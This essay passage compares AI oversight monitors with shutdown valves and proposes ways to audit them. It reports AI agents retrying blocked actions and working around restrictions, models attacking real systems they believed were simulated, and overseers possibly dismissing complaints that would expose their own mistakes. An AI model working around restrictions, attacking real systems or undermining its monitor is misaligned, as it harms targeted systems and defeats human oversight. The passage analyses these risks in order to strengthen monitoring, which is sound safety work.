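These channels cost money and require companies to share secrets. Some are also less independent than others. OpenAI's employees can propose that the company disclose a safety incident, but disagreements go to its own Safety Advisory Group. Outside assessors depend on the developer for access. If a company uses the same model to oversee its agents and sort complaints, the model may dismiss the complaints that would reveal its mistakes.

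### How models differ from valves

Hauge and colleagues had records of about 25 million hours of operation, which let them estimate how often shutdown valves fail. An overseer model could judge millions of actions in a few weeks, but those judgments would all test the same version, which its developer might replace within months. As with the parking software, a long record from one version is weak evidence about the next. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats the rigorous safety arguments of aviation and nuclear power as an aspiration, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

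A plant usually stays shut after an automatic shutdown, whereas a blocked agent tries again. Anthropic describes many of the actions in its October report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. If an overseer misses 7 per cent of harmful attempts, independently each time, an agent has about a 20 per cent chance of getting at least one through in three attempts, and a 77 per cent chance in 20. A limit on the number of blocks is therefore an important safeguard, even though reaching it sends decisions back to a tired user.

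An overseen model may also respond to its overseer in ways that make the overseer less reliable, which a valve cannot do.

Models also explain their actions, and investigators have to decide how far to trust those explanations. In July, Anthropic concluded that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, which is what the models had written. In September, it called that claim too strong because it had found that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

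Stored transcripts give AI oversight a clear advantage over a police patrol or a nurse's shift, because a developer can re-examine old cases whenever it gets a better monitor or learns of a new kind of failure. Anthropic's wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but Claude did the second stage, so the search could have missed any incident of a kind Claude tends to misjudge. People or a quite different monitor could check a sample of the transcripts that Claude cleared. Planting some incidents in that sample would help measure how many these checkers miss.
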